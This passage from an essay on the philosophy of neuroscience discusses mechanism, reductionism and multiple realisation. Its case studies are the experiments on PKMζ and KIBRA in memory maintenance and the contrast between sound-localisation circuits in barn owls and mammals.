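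One example is the slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease. Patients might move slowly to stay accurate, if they can no longer move both quickly and precisely. An experiment on reaching tested this by requiring patients to move at set speeds. They were as accurate as healthy people, but needed more attempts to produce enough movements at the faster speeds. This suggested that patients could move fast but were less inclined to make the effort. Studying behaviour alone had given researchers something much more specific to look for in the brain than "the cause of slowness".

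The LIP experiments support Krakauer and colleagues' argument quite well. Researchers cannot clearly interpret the effect of silencing LIP with a drug until they distinguish a bias from a loss of sensitivity, early trials from late ones, and a judgement about motion from a preference for one side. But the experiments also show why careful study of behaviour is not enough. Katz and colleagues analysed their monkeys' choices in detail, including how much weight the animals gave to each of seven successive pulses of motion, but this analysis could not have shown whether the monkeys needed LIP. Krakauer and colleagues' argument is mainly about what should come before manipulation, which they do not oppose.

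### How widely to use the word "mechanism"

Part of the disagreement is about language. Neuroscientists use "mechanism" for anything from a molecule that opens a channel to a set of brain areas that become active during a task. In *Causation in neuroscience* (2024), the philosopher Lauren Ross and the neuroscientist Dani Bassett recommend keeping the word for its narrower, traditional meaning of a causal system described in detail at a lower scale than the outcome it produces. Many researchers assume that a real explanation must supply such detail, but Ross and Bassett think that other kinds of causal system can explain too, and that calling them all mechanisms hides their differences. *What are mechanisms?* (Ross and Bassett, 2024), a shorter piece for the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, describes causes as factors that can control, predict and explain their effects.

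On this usage, the dots experiments have found causes of the monkey's choice and part of the pathway from eye to decision, but not yet a mechanism for adding up evidence. That is a fair description of the research, but the narrow meaning excludes mechanisms with large parts. Craver's idea of a mechanism doesn't depend on scale, so a few large areas could count as one if each had a known activity and a known place in the organisation. Whether researchers know what each part does seems to matter more than its size.

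Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell criticise the focus on mechanisms for a different reason. *Beyond Mechanism* (2025) argues that neuroscientists look too narrowly for the neural events that immediately produce a behaviour, and that explanations should also include what neural activity means to the animal and how the animal's history gave the activity that meaning. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* presents the idea to a wider audience. It accepts that scientists can observe and manipulate the brain's workings, but holds that "it is meaning that drives the mechanism".

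In the dots task, a monkey looks at the left light after leftward motion because experimenters rewarded it for doing so. If they had rewarded the opposite rule, stimulating the same MT neurons would have made it look the other way. Someone who knew every connection in the trained brain could predict the monkey's next choice, but would need to know its training history to explain why the connections were like that.

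This does not require a new kind of causation, since training passes Woodward's test because changing the rewards changes the choices. The claim that meaning drives the mechanism is harder to test. An experimenter can change what a burst of MT activity means to a monkey by retraining the monkey, but retraining also changes its synapses. If the meaning consists partly in those connections, an intervention on the meaning is fat-handed in the way Baumgartner and Gebharter described.

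## Long-term memory: molecules, synapses or systems

Learning changes an animal's synapses, and the resulting memory can last for years, although the proteins in those synapses break down within days to months. To explain how a memory lasts, researchers have studied molecules, synapses, groups of neurons and the whole hippocampus. The philosophers John Bickle and Carl Craver disagree about whether a molecular explanation makes explanations at higher levels unnecessary. Protein kinase Mzeta (PKMζ), an enzyme in neurons, is a good test case because experimenters have erased rodents' memories for places by interfering with it, but have also bred mice that remember places without it.

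### Remembering where the shocks were

Many of these experiments use a task called active place avoidance. A mouse walks on a round platform, 40 centimetres across, that turns once a minute. It gets a mild shock in one 60-degree sector, which stays fixed relative to the room and which the mouse can locate only by landmarks around the room. The mouse can't avoid the shock by standing still, because the platform carries it towards the shock zone. If it stops directly opposite the middle of the zone, it reaches the edge in 25 seconds. To test memory, the experimenters switch off the shock and time how long the mouse takes to enter the zone.

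The capacity to avoid one part of the room a day or a month after training has candidate explanations at four levels of organisation.

The smallest parts are receptors and enzymes. Neurons in the hippocampus excite one another mainly with glutamate, which opens channels called AMPA receptors and depolarises the receiving cell. NMDA receptors also respond to glutamate, but magnesium ions block them unless the cell is already depolarised. They therefore open and let in calcium when both cells are active together. The calcium activates kinases, enzymes that alter other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them, and the synapse gains more AMPA receptors.

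Long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after strong stimulation, is the candidate mechanism for long-term memory at the level of synapses. Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo described it in rabbits in 1973. Two one-second bursts of 100 pulses per second can strengthen synapses in a slice of mouse hippocampus for hours. The early phase of LTP fades within an hour or two, while the late phase lasts longer and needs newly made proteins. Unstimulated synapses stay as they were, so LTP could store particular information.

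The groups of neurons that were active during learning are larger still. Researchers can label these cells in a mouse and later switch them on with light. The mouse may then freeze as if it were back where it received a shock. Finally, the hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Together they form a map that a mouse could use to work out where it is relative to the shock zone.

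### Bickle's ruthless reductionism and Craver's reply

In *Philosophy and Neuroscience* (2003), Bickle defended what he calls "ruthless" reductionism. He thinks neuroscientists already explain behaviour directly by intervening on molecules and tracking what the animal does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experimenters change the activity of a molecule in particular neurons, with a drug or by altering a gene.
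2. They measure the animal's behaviour, and use controls to rule out effects on its senses, movement or motivation.
3. If the behaviour changes as they predicted, the molecular pathway explains it, together with the anatomy that connects those neurons to the muscles.
4. Psychology and systems neuroscience then have only a heuristic role. They help researchers decide which behaviour to test and where in the brain to look, but they add nothing to the finished explanation.

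Fodor's objection to bridge laws does not apply to Bickle, who does not try to derive the laws of psychology from those of chemistry. One of his main examples is CREB, a protein that switches on genes in neurons. In 1994, researchers reported that mice without the main forms of CREB could remember a shock for half an hour but had largely forgotten it by the next day. In *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, Bickle (2021) argues that such experiments fit ruthless reductionism better than they fit accounts like Craver's.

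Craver's main example of a mechanism with several levels is a rodent's memory for places. The animal finds its way partly because its hippocampus forms a map, the map forms partly because synapses grow stronger, and the synapses grow stronger partly because NMDA receptors open. Each of these activities is a component of the one before it. Explaining how the animal knows where it is requires describing the map, while explaining why a synapse stayed strong requires describing molecules. Many cells contain kinases that have nothing to do with memory. On Craver's account, a kinase is relevant to place memory only because of what it does in certain synapses, which are relevant because of what they do in the hippocampus.

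Craver also thinks that Bickle has the history wrong. LTP came out of research on the anatomy and physiology of the hippocampus, and researchers connected it firmly with memory only later. They then worked upwards to behaviour as well as downwards to molecules.

### A peptide that erased memories

PKMζ belongs to the protein kinase C (PKC) family. Most of its relatives have a regulatory part that keeps them switched off until a signal arrives. PKMζ lacks this part, so it is active as soon as a neuron makes it. Strong stimulation of a synapse prompts the neuron to make more. The neurologist Todd Sacktor proposed that this constant activity keeps synapses strong after learning. His group tested this with ZIP, a short peptide that copies the missing regulatory part and blocks the kinase.

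*Enhance, delete, incept*, a review of ways to manipulate memory, reports that rats permanently lost a place-avoidance memory when experimenters injected ZIP into their hippocampus a day after training. It also reports that ZIP in the insula erased a learned taste aversion. A defective version of PKMζ, which interferes with the normal one, also disrupted taste aversion, and extra copies of normal PKMζ enhanced it.

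Other experiments linked these losses to the levels in between. In *PKMζ Inhibition Reverses Learning-Induced Increases in Hippocampal Synaptic Strength and Memory* (2010), Madroñal, Gruart and colleagues trained animals to blink in response to a signal. ZIP reversed both the learned response and the strengthening of hippocampal synapses that had accompanied learning. In 2012 Jeremy Barry and colleagues found that ZIP also disrupted the stable firing of place cells in familiar surroundings.

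This looked like a success for Bickle's approach. He and the neuroscientist Alcino Silva hold that a strong case for a molecule's role needs evidence from blocking it, boosting it and observing it without interference. PKMζ had all three once later measurements showed that its levels in the hippocampus stay raised for at least a month after place training.

But ZIP may not have erased memories by blocking PKMζ. In *Cationic peptides erase memories by removing synaptic AMPA receptors through endophilin-mediated endocytosis*, Stokes, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) noticed that six of ZIP's 13 amino acids carry a positive charge. Positively charged peptides can make cells take in parts of their own membrane, along with any receptors there. The researchers tried several such peptides on cultured cells, including TAT, whose sequence is unlike ZIP's. All of them removed AMPA receptors from the cell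 surface, and those with more charge removed more.

They also silenced cultured hippocampal neurons for two days, which makes the cells compensate by adding AMPA receptors. The amount of receptor on the surface rose to 1.63 times normal. Ten minutes of ZIP brought it back to 1.00, and TAT brought it to 0.92. Neither peptide reduced surface receptors on neurons that had not already added extra ones, which may be why ZIP can erase a memory without stopping synapses from working. Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Discovery of a New Synaptic Mechanism Through Which Memories Are Maintained* reports that mice could learn again after such a loss.

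If Stokes and colleagues are right, ZIP fails Woodward's second condition as an intervention on PKMζ, because it affects memory by a route that bypasses the kinase. Even careful behavioural tests could not have revealed this, since a mouse forgets in the same way whichever route the drug takes. Sacktor's group replies that ZIP is selective at the doses they use, and that it has no effect when another treatment stops neurons from removing AMPA receptors. That last result fits either account, because both hold that ZIP works by removing AMPA receptors. The ZIP experiments are therefore better evidence about synapses than about PKMζ.

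### Mice without PKMζ

In 2013 two groups, led by Robert Messing and Richard Huganir, published studies of mice that lacked the gene for PKMζ. The mice had normal LTP and memory, and ZIP still disrupted both. Another molecule may have taken over PKMζ's role while the mice were developing, but *aPKC in neuronal differentiation, maturation and function* points out that one of the groups also deleted the gene in adult mice, whose LTP remained normal.

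Sacktor's group suspected that PKCι/λ, a close relative of PKMζ, compensates for it in mice that lack it. In normal mice, PKCι/λ increases after strong stimulation but returns to its usual level within three hours. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2016), in *Compensation for PKMζ in long-term potentiation and spatial long-term memory*, found that in mice without PKMζ it stayed raised for at least three hours. To test whether this lasting increase mattered, they used two treatments that should have opposite effects in the two kinds of mice.

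One was antisense DNA, a short strand that stops a neuron from making PKMζ by binding to the RNA that carries the instructions. It should harm memory only in mice that have those instructions. The experimenters injected it into the hippocampus before each of three training sessions. A day later, 12 normal mice that had received it remembered the shock zone less well than 12 that had received a scrambled strand. Among mice without PKMζ, the 11 that had received the antisense strand remembered the zone about as well as the 8 that had received the scrambled one. But the statistical evidence that the treatment affected the two kinds of mice differently was weak (*p* = 0.049).

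The other treatment was ICAP, a drug that blocks PKCι/λ but not PKMζ. The experimenters injected it a day after training and tested the mice two hours later. Seven mice without PKMζ had forgotten the shock zone, while eight normal mice remembered it. The researchers acknowledge that ICAP might also block other molecules.

A more recent study by the same group avoids that problem by deleting genes. In *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial*, Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) first dealt with the argument from adult mice by showing that compensation does not need a lifetime without PKMζ. When they deleted the PKMζ gene in adults, PKCι/λ increased within a week. A week after place training, other mice that had lost the gene as adults had about a quarter of the normal amount of PKMζ and about four times the normal amount of PKCι/λ.

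They then used a virus to delete the PKCι/λ gene in the hippocampus of mice born without PKMζ. LTP in slices from these animals lasted only an hour or two. Eight mice with neither kinase learned to avoid the shock during a training session, but in a test the day after their last session they did no better than before training, while eight that still had PKCι/λ remembered to avoid it.

The researchers also suggest why deleting a gene triggers compensation but antisense DNA does not. A deleted gene can leave behind fragments of RNA, which may prompt the cell to increase its production of related proteins. But compensation fails in the prefrontal cortex, where mice without PKMζ have no LTP.

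### How a memory can outlast its molecules

In 1984 Francis Crick asked how a memory could outlast the molecules that store it. If half the molecules of a protein break down every two days, only about one in 33,000 of the originals remains after a month. Crick suggested that proteins at a synapse might interact so that new copies could replace old ones without losing the information.

Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) propose in *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory* that PKMζ does this together with KIBRA, a protein that helps organise the receiving side of a synapse. Human genetic studies had already linked variants of the KIBRA gene to differences in memory. In slices of mouse hippocampus, strong stimulation increased the number of places where the two proteins lay within 40 nanometres of each other. The increase was still present three hours later and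 was confined to the stimulated layer.

The researchers then broke the bond with two unrelated substances, ζ-stat and K-ZAP. Both reversed late LTP in normal mice without weakening other synapses, and neither affected mice that lacked PKMζ. The side effects that cast doubt on ZIP are therefore less likely here, since a drug that disrupted memory in some other way should have affected those mice too. In slices treated with ζ-stat, the synapses were still weak four hours after the researchers washed it out. If the bond had only helped to express a strength stored elsewhere, that strength should have returned.

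In the place-avoidance task, the researchers injected ζ-stat a day after training and tested the mice two days later. Eleven normal mice given ζ-stat had forgotten the shock zone, while 11 given only the fluid remembered it. The treated mice could still learn to avoid a new zone. K-ZAP erased the memory even when the researchers waited four weeks after training. They compared nine treated mice with seven untreated ones.

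The Transmitter quotes the team's comparison with the ship of Theseus, which survived for generations because people kept replacing its worn planks. *Oligomer logic of memory molecules*, a 2026 commentary, explains that a single KIBRA–PKMζ pair could not last this way, because it would break down within days. *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* (Hsieh, Cano and colleagues, 2026) suggests that three or more pairs join into a cluster. When one molecule breaks down, the others keep its place open for a new one. AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, placed ζ-stat's binding site where the pairs would join. In a test with five mice per group, ζ-stat erased a four-week-old memory. Since the clusters come from a model and a predicted structure, this is still a how-possibly account of how the memory lasts.

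Quanta Magazine's *The Molecular Bond That Helps Secure Your Memories* (2025) quotes an assessment of the 2024 work as "a very convincing case". But most of the evidence comes from Sacktor, his colleague André Fenton and their collaborators, often with fewer than a dozen animals per group, although a separate team led by Wei Lu reported in 2016 that blocking PKMζ production prevents late LTP and long-term memory in normal animals. KIBRA's role is also more complicated than holding one kinase in place. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* reports that mice have poor spatial memory both when they lack KIBRA and when their neurons make about 2.5 times the normal amount.

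### One synaptic explanation for both kinds of mice

The experiments give the following pattern for long-term memory.

| Treatment | Normal mice | Mice without PKMζ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | Kept |
| ZIP | Lost | Lost |
| Antisense DNA against PKMζ | Lost | Kept |
| ICAP, which blocks PKCι/λ | Kept | Lost |
| ζ-stat or K-ZAP, which break the KIBRA–PKMζ bond | Lost | Kept |
| Deletion of the PKCι/λ gene | Kept, because PKMζ compensates | Lost |

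The claim that a mouse remembers because PKMζ keeps certain synapses strong seems to be true of normal mice but is false of mice without PKMζ. The more general claim that it remembers because certain synapses stay strong may be true of both. In each of these experiments, late LTP and memory either both survived or both disappeared. The synaptic explanation therefore answers a what-if question about both kinds of mice, by implying that they would have forgotten if the strengthening had faded.

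This does not prove that the strengthening causes the memory. A drug that acts on a kinase might affect LTP and memory separately. In 2014, Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues came closer to intervening on synaptic strength itself. They used light to stimulate a pathway into the amygdala of rats that had learned to fear that stimulation. A pattern of light that weakened the synapses removed the fear, and one that strengthened them brought it back.

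However, synaptic strength may not hold everything an animal has learned. In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues gave mice a shock in a box and, just afterwards, a drug that stops neurons from making proteins. The mice later showed little fear of the box, and synapses had not strengthened as usual on the hippocampal neurons that had been active during learning. Yet when the researchers switched on those neurons with light, the mice froze. Some of the memory had survived, perhaps in the pattern of connections among the cells.

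Bickle could accept much of this, because he counts synaptic changes as part of cellular and molecular neuroscience. His fourth step is harder to defend. If the shock zone had been on the north side of the room rather than the south, the mouse would have avoided the north. As far as anyone knows, its strengthened synapses would still have contained the same bond between KIBRA and PKMζ. But a different set of synapses would have grown stronger, and that matters because of the places their cells respond to. Bickle allows anatomy into his explanations, but neighbouring place cells often respond to places far apart, so researchers can't work out from anatomy alone which place a cell responds to. They have to record from the cells while the animal moves around. The map is therefore part of the explanation of why the mouse avoids this place and not another.

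This supports Craver's view that different levels answer different questions, but it does not show that higher levels take priority in general. A more detailed description of the map would not explain how a month-old memory survives the loss of its original proteins.

### Do the two kinases count as one kind?

Normal mice and mice without PKMζ look like a case of multiple realisation, since different molecules keep the memory in each. A reductionist can reply that the difference is too small to count. PKMζ and PKCι/λ both belong to the "atypical" branch of the PKC family and have very similar catalytic parts, and ZIP blocks both. When Tsokas and colleagues put either kinase into hippocampal neurons, the cells' synapses grew stronger. "A persistently active atypical PKC keeps the synapses strong" is a molecular explanation that covers both kinds of mice. The two enzymes resemble each other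 in structure as well as in effect, so the explanation is not the sort of arbitrary list joined by "or" that Fodor complained about.

This reply is partly right. Researchers can describe molecules more or less finely, so they have more options than a narrow molecular explanation and a broad synaptic one. But normal mice also have PKCι/λ, and blocking it a day after training does not make them forget. The explanation therefore works only if it says that the kinase stays active in the strengthened synapses, as well as that it belongs to the atypical branch. This identifies the molecule partly by its place in a larger mechanism, as Craver said the explanation must.

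The two kinases also work differently. PKCι/λ has the regulatory part that PKMζ lacks, so something else, possibly another protein that binds to it, has to keep it switched on. It also binds to KIBRA about ten times less than PKMζ does. When Tsokas and colleagues changed two amino acids in PKMζ to match those in PKCι/λ, its binding to KIBRA became similarly weak. Whether the two kinases count as two realisers or one depends on which differences are relevant, and philosophers have proposed several criteria for deciding this.

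It is also unclear whether the two kinds of mice have the same capacity. After half-hour training sessions, they remember the shock zone about equally well. But Tsokas and colleagues found that with ten-minute sessions, normal mice came to stay out of the zone for more than 500 seconds, and mice without PKMζ for only about half as long. Early in training, the mutants also tended to wait just beside the zone, where the turning platform would soon carry them into it. In another test, a day after exploring several objects, normal mice noticed that two of them had swapped positions, but the mutants did not. If the capacity is avoiding a place after thorough training, both kinds of mice have it, but if it includes learning quickly or remembering which object was where, PKCι/λ is an imperfect substitute for PKMζ.

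Even normal mice may not rely on atypical PKCs for every memory. If they have learned to fear a box in which they were shocked, they still fear it after experimenters inject ζ-stat into the hippocampus. ZIP, which blocks both kinases, does not remove this fear either. The memory might depend on other molecules in the hippocampus or on another part of the brain. In either case, the reductionist's broader description would not cover it.

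## Locating sounds: barn owls and mammals

Barn owls and gerbils offer a bigger contrast than the two kinases that can maintain a mouse's memory. Both animals locate a sound partly by the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. But their last common ancestor had no eardrums, and their brainstems seem to use the time difference in different ways. This makes them one of the better candidates for the multiple realisation that Putnam thought so likely.

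### Two ears and the speed of sound

A person's ears are about 0.2 metres apart. A sound from 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead has to travel about 0.2 × sin 30° = 0.1 metres further to reach the left ear. Sound travels through air at 343 metres per second, so it gets there about 0.29 milliseconds late. In general, the interaural time difference (ITD) is

ITD = *d* sin *θ* ÷ *c*,

where *d* is the distance between the ears, *θ* the direction of the sound and *c* the speed of sound. An animal that knows the ITD can find the direction from sin *θ* = *c* × ITD ÷ *d*.

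This formula assumes that sound passes straight through the head. If sound instead bends around a round head, the ITD is (*d* ÷ 2*c*)(*θ* + sin *θ*), with *θ* in radians. That gives 0.30 milliseconds at 30 degrees and 0.75 milliseconds for a sound directly to one side. *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons* (Sierksma and Borst, 2024) gives the same human maximum, and about 0.13 milliseconds for the much smaller head of a Mongolian gerbil.

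This derivation uses no facts about neurons. Two microphones 0.2 metres apart would pick up the same sound 0.29 milliseconds apart, and a computer connected to them would have to solve the same equation, with the same ambiguity. Since sin 30° equals sin 150°, a sound in front and to the right gives the same ITD as one behind and to the right. In Marr's terms, these facts belong to the computational level.

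The function is more complicated for real heads. Benichoux, Fontaine and colleagues (2015), in *Neural tuning matches frequency-dependent time differences between the ears*, found that the ITD from a fixed direction changes with the sound's frequency, because sound bends around a cat's head and body and reflects off the ground. This correction to the function also comes from acoustics.

According to *Microseconds Matter* (Carr and MacLeod, 2010), humans and barn owls can both distinguish sounds about 2 degrees apart. For a person facing the sound, a 2-degree shift changes the interaural time difference (ITD) by about 20 microseconds. An action potential lasts about a millisecond, 50 times as long.

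### Jeffress's delay lines

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit of coincidence detectors and delay lines that could measure such differences. The coincidence detectors are neurons that fire most when signals from the two ears arrive together. The delay lines are axons of different lengths, which bring the signals to the detectors at different times.

If a sound reaches the right ear 0.29 milliseconds before the left, the two signals arrive together at a detector whose axon from the right ear takes 0.29 milliseconds longer to carry the signal than its axon from the left. If signals travel at 5 metres per second, the axon from the right ear has to be about 1.5 millimetres longer. When each detector in a row has a slightly different delay, the row forms a map in which the position of the most active neuron shows the direction of the sound. Neuroscientists call this a place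 code or labelled-line code.

Jeffress had a how-possibly model, since nobody had found the axons. Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found them in the barn owl and published a detailed account in 1990. Signals from the two ears first meet in the nucleus laminaris, in the owl's brainstem. Axons from one ear enter it from above and axons from the other enter from below. As Carr and Konishi moved an electrode downwards, signals from one ear arrived later and later, while signals from the other arrived earlier and earlier. Neurons at different depths therefore receive coincident signals at different ITDs, as the model requires.

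The anatomy differs somewhat from Jeffress's diagram, in which the axons from the two ears have equal lengths. Carr and MacLeod report that the path from the opposite ear is much longer in both birds and mammals. In chickens, differences in axon thickness and insulation speed up signals on the longer path.

### Broad tuning in small mammals

The corresponding neurons in mammals are in the medial superior olive (MSO), and for decades Jeffress's circuit was the textbook account of them too. In 2001 David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer published recordings from guinea pigs that did not fit it. They measured each neuron's best ITD, the time difference at which it fires most. In many neurons that respond to low frequencies, the best ITD was larger than any the animal's head can produce. As a sound moves towards the opposite side, such a neuron keeps firing faster but never reaches its peak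 rate.

A neuron like this can still be very informative. Suppose its firing rate, in spikes per second, depends on the ITD and the frequency *f* as follows:

rate = 50 + 50 cos(2π*f* × (ITD − best ITD)).

For a 500-hertz tone, 20 microseconds is a hundredth of a cycle. A change of that size from the peak of the curve lowers the rate by only 0.1 spikes per second, but on the steepest part it changes the rate by about 3. Barn owls can also use timing at 5,000 hertz, where 20 microseconds is a tenth of a cycle and the same change from the peak lowers the rate by nearly 10. A map of peaks therefore suits an owl better than a small mammal that relies on lower frequencies.

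An animal could work out a sound's direction from the slopes by comparing activity in its two hemispheres. MSO neurons on each side mostly prefer sounds from the opposite side. Let *x* be the number of milliseconds by which the right ear leads, and suppose the left MSO fires at 50 + 300*x* and the right MSO at 50 − 300*x*. The rates are equal for a sound straight ahead. If the right ear leads by 0.1 milliseconds, the left MSO fires at 80 and the right at 20. A louder sound might double both rates, to 160 and 40, but the difference divided by the total would still be 0.6. Two broadly tuned channels, one in each hemisphere, are therefore enough to represent the whole range of directions.

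This scheme implies an illusion. If a long sound from the right reduces the left channel's firing by a fifth, the two channels' rates match when a sound reaches the right ear about 0.02 milliseconds before the left. A sound straight ahead should then seem to come from the left, away from the earlier sound. Grothe and Pecka (2014), in *The natural history of sound localization in mammals*, report that human listeners make errors in this direction, and that firing in gerbil MSO neurons drops enough after a long sound to explain the errors. They think mammals mainly represent where sounds are relative to one another, not their absolute positions.

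Other evidence counts against the simplest two-channel model. *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization* points out that removing one inferior colliculus, the midbrain area to which the MSO projects, impairs localisation only on the opposite side. If the animal had to compare the two hemispheres, it should have trouble on both sides. The gerbil also fits the model only partly. Sierksma and Borst found that 65 per cent of best ITDs in adults fall within the natural range of ±0.13 milliseconds. They describe the gerbil MSO as a hybrid in which many low-frequency neurons use slopes and high-frequency neurons use peaks, but they know of no persuasive evidence that mammals arrange these neurons in a map.

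### Where the gerbil's delays come from

An MSO neuron has a best ITD whatever code it uses, and in 2002 Antje Brand, Benedikt Grothe and colleagues proposed that inhibition sets it. Each MSO neuron receives both excitation and inhibition from each ear. If inhibition from the opposite ear arrives slightly before that ear's excitation, it could delay the peak of the excitation. When Brand's team blocked the inhibition in gerbils with strychnine, the best ITDs moved towards zero. Grothe and Pecka later concluded that inhibition from the opposite ear is too weak to set the best ITD alone and that inhibition from the near ear contributes.

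Sierksma and Borst think strychnine probably shifted the tuning by acting on a different set of ion channels. If so, the drug bypassed the supposed cause, as ZIP may have done in the memory experiments. Inhibition in the MSO also decays slowly. *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*, a 2025 review, reports that inhibitory currents take about 1.5 milliseconds to decay, compared with a quarter of a millisecond for excitatory ones. That doesn't rule inhibition out, since it could still begin at a precise moment.

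Sierksma and Borst give more weight to travel time. Best ITDs averaged about 0.25 milliseconds in gerbils 18 to 21 days old, well outside the natural range, and 0.04 milliseconds in adults. The researchers also played clicks to each ear separately and timed the neurons' first spikes. The extra time taken by signals from the opposite ear correlated with best ITD (*r* = 0.71). In their computer model, synapses that are active just before a neuron fires grow stronger, which gradually brings the best ITDs into the natural range. Nobody has yet observed this kind of learning in MSO neurons, so the model is a how-possibly account.

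Travel time alone can't explain a neuron's best ITD, at least in cats. A fixed delay line should give a neuron the same best ITD at every frequency, but Benichoux and colleagues describe a neuron in the cat's midbrain whose best ITD was 500 microseconds at 400 hertz, 345 at 600 and 158 at 900. Across 186 neurons, the best ITD varied with frequency by 128 microseconds on average. This variation resembled the way real ITDs change with frequency. They suggest that it arises because a neuron's inputs from the two ears respond best to slightly different frequencies.

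Researchers had not settled the matter by 2025. That year, *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction*, a collaborative modelling project, still gave inhibition a central role and cited the strychnine experiments as support.

The textbook contrast also oversimplifies the owl. Carr and MacLeod report that owls appear to use the slopes of their tuning curves as well as the peaks. *Distinct Correlation Structure Supporting a Rate-Code for Sound Localization* describes neurons in the owl's forebrain that do not form a map and whose activity would suit a code based on firing rates. The contrast is clearest in the brainstem, where owls have an orderly map of delays and gerbils apparently do not.

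### Do the differences count?

The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think that genuine multiple realisation is much rarer than most philosophers suppose. Polger and Shapiro (2016), in *The Multiple Realization Book*, ask for more than a shared capacity and some physical difference. Their conditions are roughly these:

1. One science, or one way of classifying things, puts the two systems in the same kind.
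2. Another puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate the systems in the second classification are among those that qualify them for the shared kind in the first.
4. The differences are distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

For example, a red corkscrew and a blue one fail the third condition, because colour does not help to remove a cork. Two corkscrews fail the fourth if they are identical except that one has a longer handle and so pulls a little harder. A waiter's corkscrew, which works as a single lever, and a winged one, which raises the screw with gears, meet all four conditions.

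The owl and the gerbil seem to meet these conditions too. Both find direction from ITDs, but neuroscientists classify their circuits differently. The differences matter to the capacity because the delays determine when a neuron fires, and the map or the pair of channels determines what its firing indicates. The circuits also differ in more than accuracy. If a long sound fatigued some of the detectors in a map, the others would still indicate the same directions, whereas in a two-channel system the apparent midline would shift. This conclusion assumes that the gerbil has no map and that its brain does not decode its neurons' activity as if they formed one.

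Some of the differences between the two animals may, like colour, be irrelevant to whether they share a mechanism. Inhibition in the MSO relies on the transmitter glycine, while inhibition in the owl's nucleus laminaris relies on GABA. That alone would hardly make them two mechanisms. But Grothe and Pecka report that most inhibition in the bird circuit is not timed to the sound and mainly keeps the neurons' responses steady as loudness changes. If inhibition in mammals does adjust timing, it has a different function there, and that difference is relevant.

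Evolution explains why the circuits could differ. Grothe and Pecka say that eardrums appeared separately in the ancestors of birds and mammals more than 200 million years ago. The ancestors of birds were large and heard low frequencies, so the time differences between their ears were large. Early mammals were smaller than mice and heard high frequencies. Their heads produced ITDs of less than 50 microseconds but cast a strong acoustic shadow, so comparing loudness at the two ears was easier. A mammalian circuit still does this by setting excitation from one ear against inhibition from the other. Grothe and Pecka argue that the MSO is a modified version of this circuit, which larger mammals used once they could hear low frequencies.

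But the individual neurons are very similar in birds and mammals. In both, they fire less when signals from the two ears are out of phase than when only one ear receives a sound, so they do more than add up their inputs. Carr and MacLeod attribute this partly to the two ears' inputs arriving on separate dendrites, and partly to potassium channels that open after a very small depolarisation and shorten each response.

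The cells resemble each other for a good reason: a neuron that added up its inputs over several milliseconds would be useless for detecting timing differences of 20 microseconds. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that what a system has to do limits what it can be made of, and that this makes Putnam's bet on varied realisers much less favourable than it looked. Fodor's examples, such as money, suggest that things with the same function become more varied the closer we look at their physics. But in barn owls and mammals, the circuits differ while their cells have much in common.

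### Comparing minds and brains at the same grain

In 1999 the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that multiple realisation often comes from describing minds coarsely and brains finely. For example, we say that a person and an octopus are both in pain, but then list detailed differences between their brains. Cao explains that, on Bechtel and Mundale's view, describing the brains just as coarsely would make them look as similar as the pains do. Describing the pains more finely would probably reveal differences between them too.

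The objection has some force here. Owls and gerbils both locate sounds by timing, and in both, neurons in the brainstem compare signals from the two ears, but these are coarse descriptions of the behaviour and the circuits. If we describe the circuits finely, we should also describe the behaviour finely. The two animals might then differ in how accurately they locate sounds, or in what they hear after a long sound from one side. If Grothe and Pecka are right that mammals represent relative positions and owls represent absolute positions, the two may not be solving quite the same problem.

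Still, the objection doesn't remove the mismatch. The relation between ITD and direction is an exact equation, accurate to microseconds, and it comes from acoustics rather than from a loose comparison of two animals. Researchers can also measure in degrees how both species turn towards a single unexpected sound. Even a precise description of this task leaves open whether the animal uses a map. The grain objection works much better against pain and hunger, which nobody can yet define so precisely.

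Bechtel and Mundale also argued that neuroscientists routinely apply what they learn in one species to another, which would be a poor strategy if mechanisms varied greatly. In research on sound localisation, the assumption that species are similar was correct for the potassium channels, but it also kept Jeffress's map in the standard account of mammals for decades. Grothe and Pecka blame conflicting results partly on the belief that birds and mammals inherited the same system.

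In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett reply that research of this kind is compatible with multiple realisation. On their account, the properties of a system's parts realise a property of the whole if together they give the whole the causal powers that define that property. Different parts can do this in different ways. What the parts can do limits what the whole can do, so psychologists have good reason to study the brain. Their evidence is mainly variation in visual cortex within a species, and they concede that nobody has yet tied this variation to a particular cognitive ability. The link between circuit and ability is much clearer in sound localisation.

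Cao notes that Aizawa and Gillett also count it as multiple realisation when differences in relevant properties compensate for each other. For example, a 3-millimetre axon that conducts at 10 metres per second gives a delay of 0.3 milliseconds, and so does a 1.5-millimetre axon that conducts at 5 metres per second. Critics can fairly ask whether these are two mechanisms or two settings of one. The owl and gerbil make a stronger case because their circuits differ in organisation as well as in the values of shared quantities.

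In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf defends multiple realisation by comparing the eyes of horseshoe crabs and mammals. Both sharpen edges by lateral inhibition, in which an active cell dampens its neighbours. In the crab, a near-random tangle of nerve branches does this with histamine. In mammals, the cells lie in orderly layers and use GABA as well as direct electrical connections. Neuroscientists already had reasons to classify these circuits separately, so the difference does not come from philosophers choosing a convenient level of detail.

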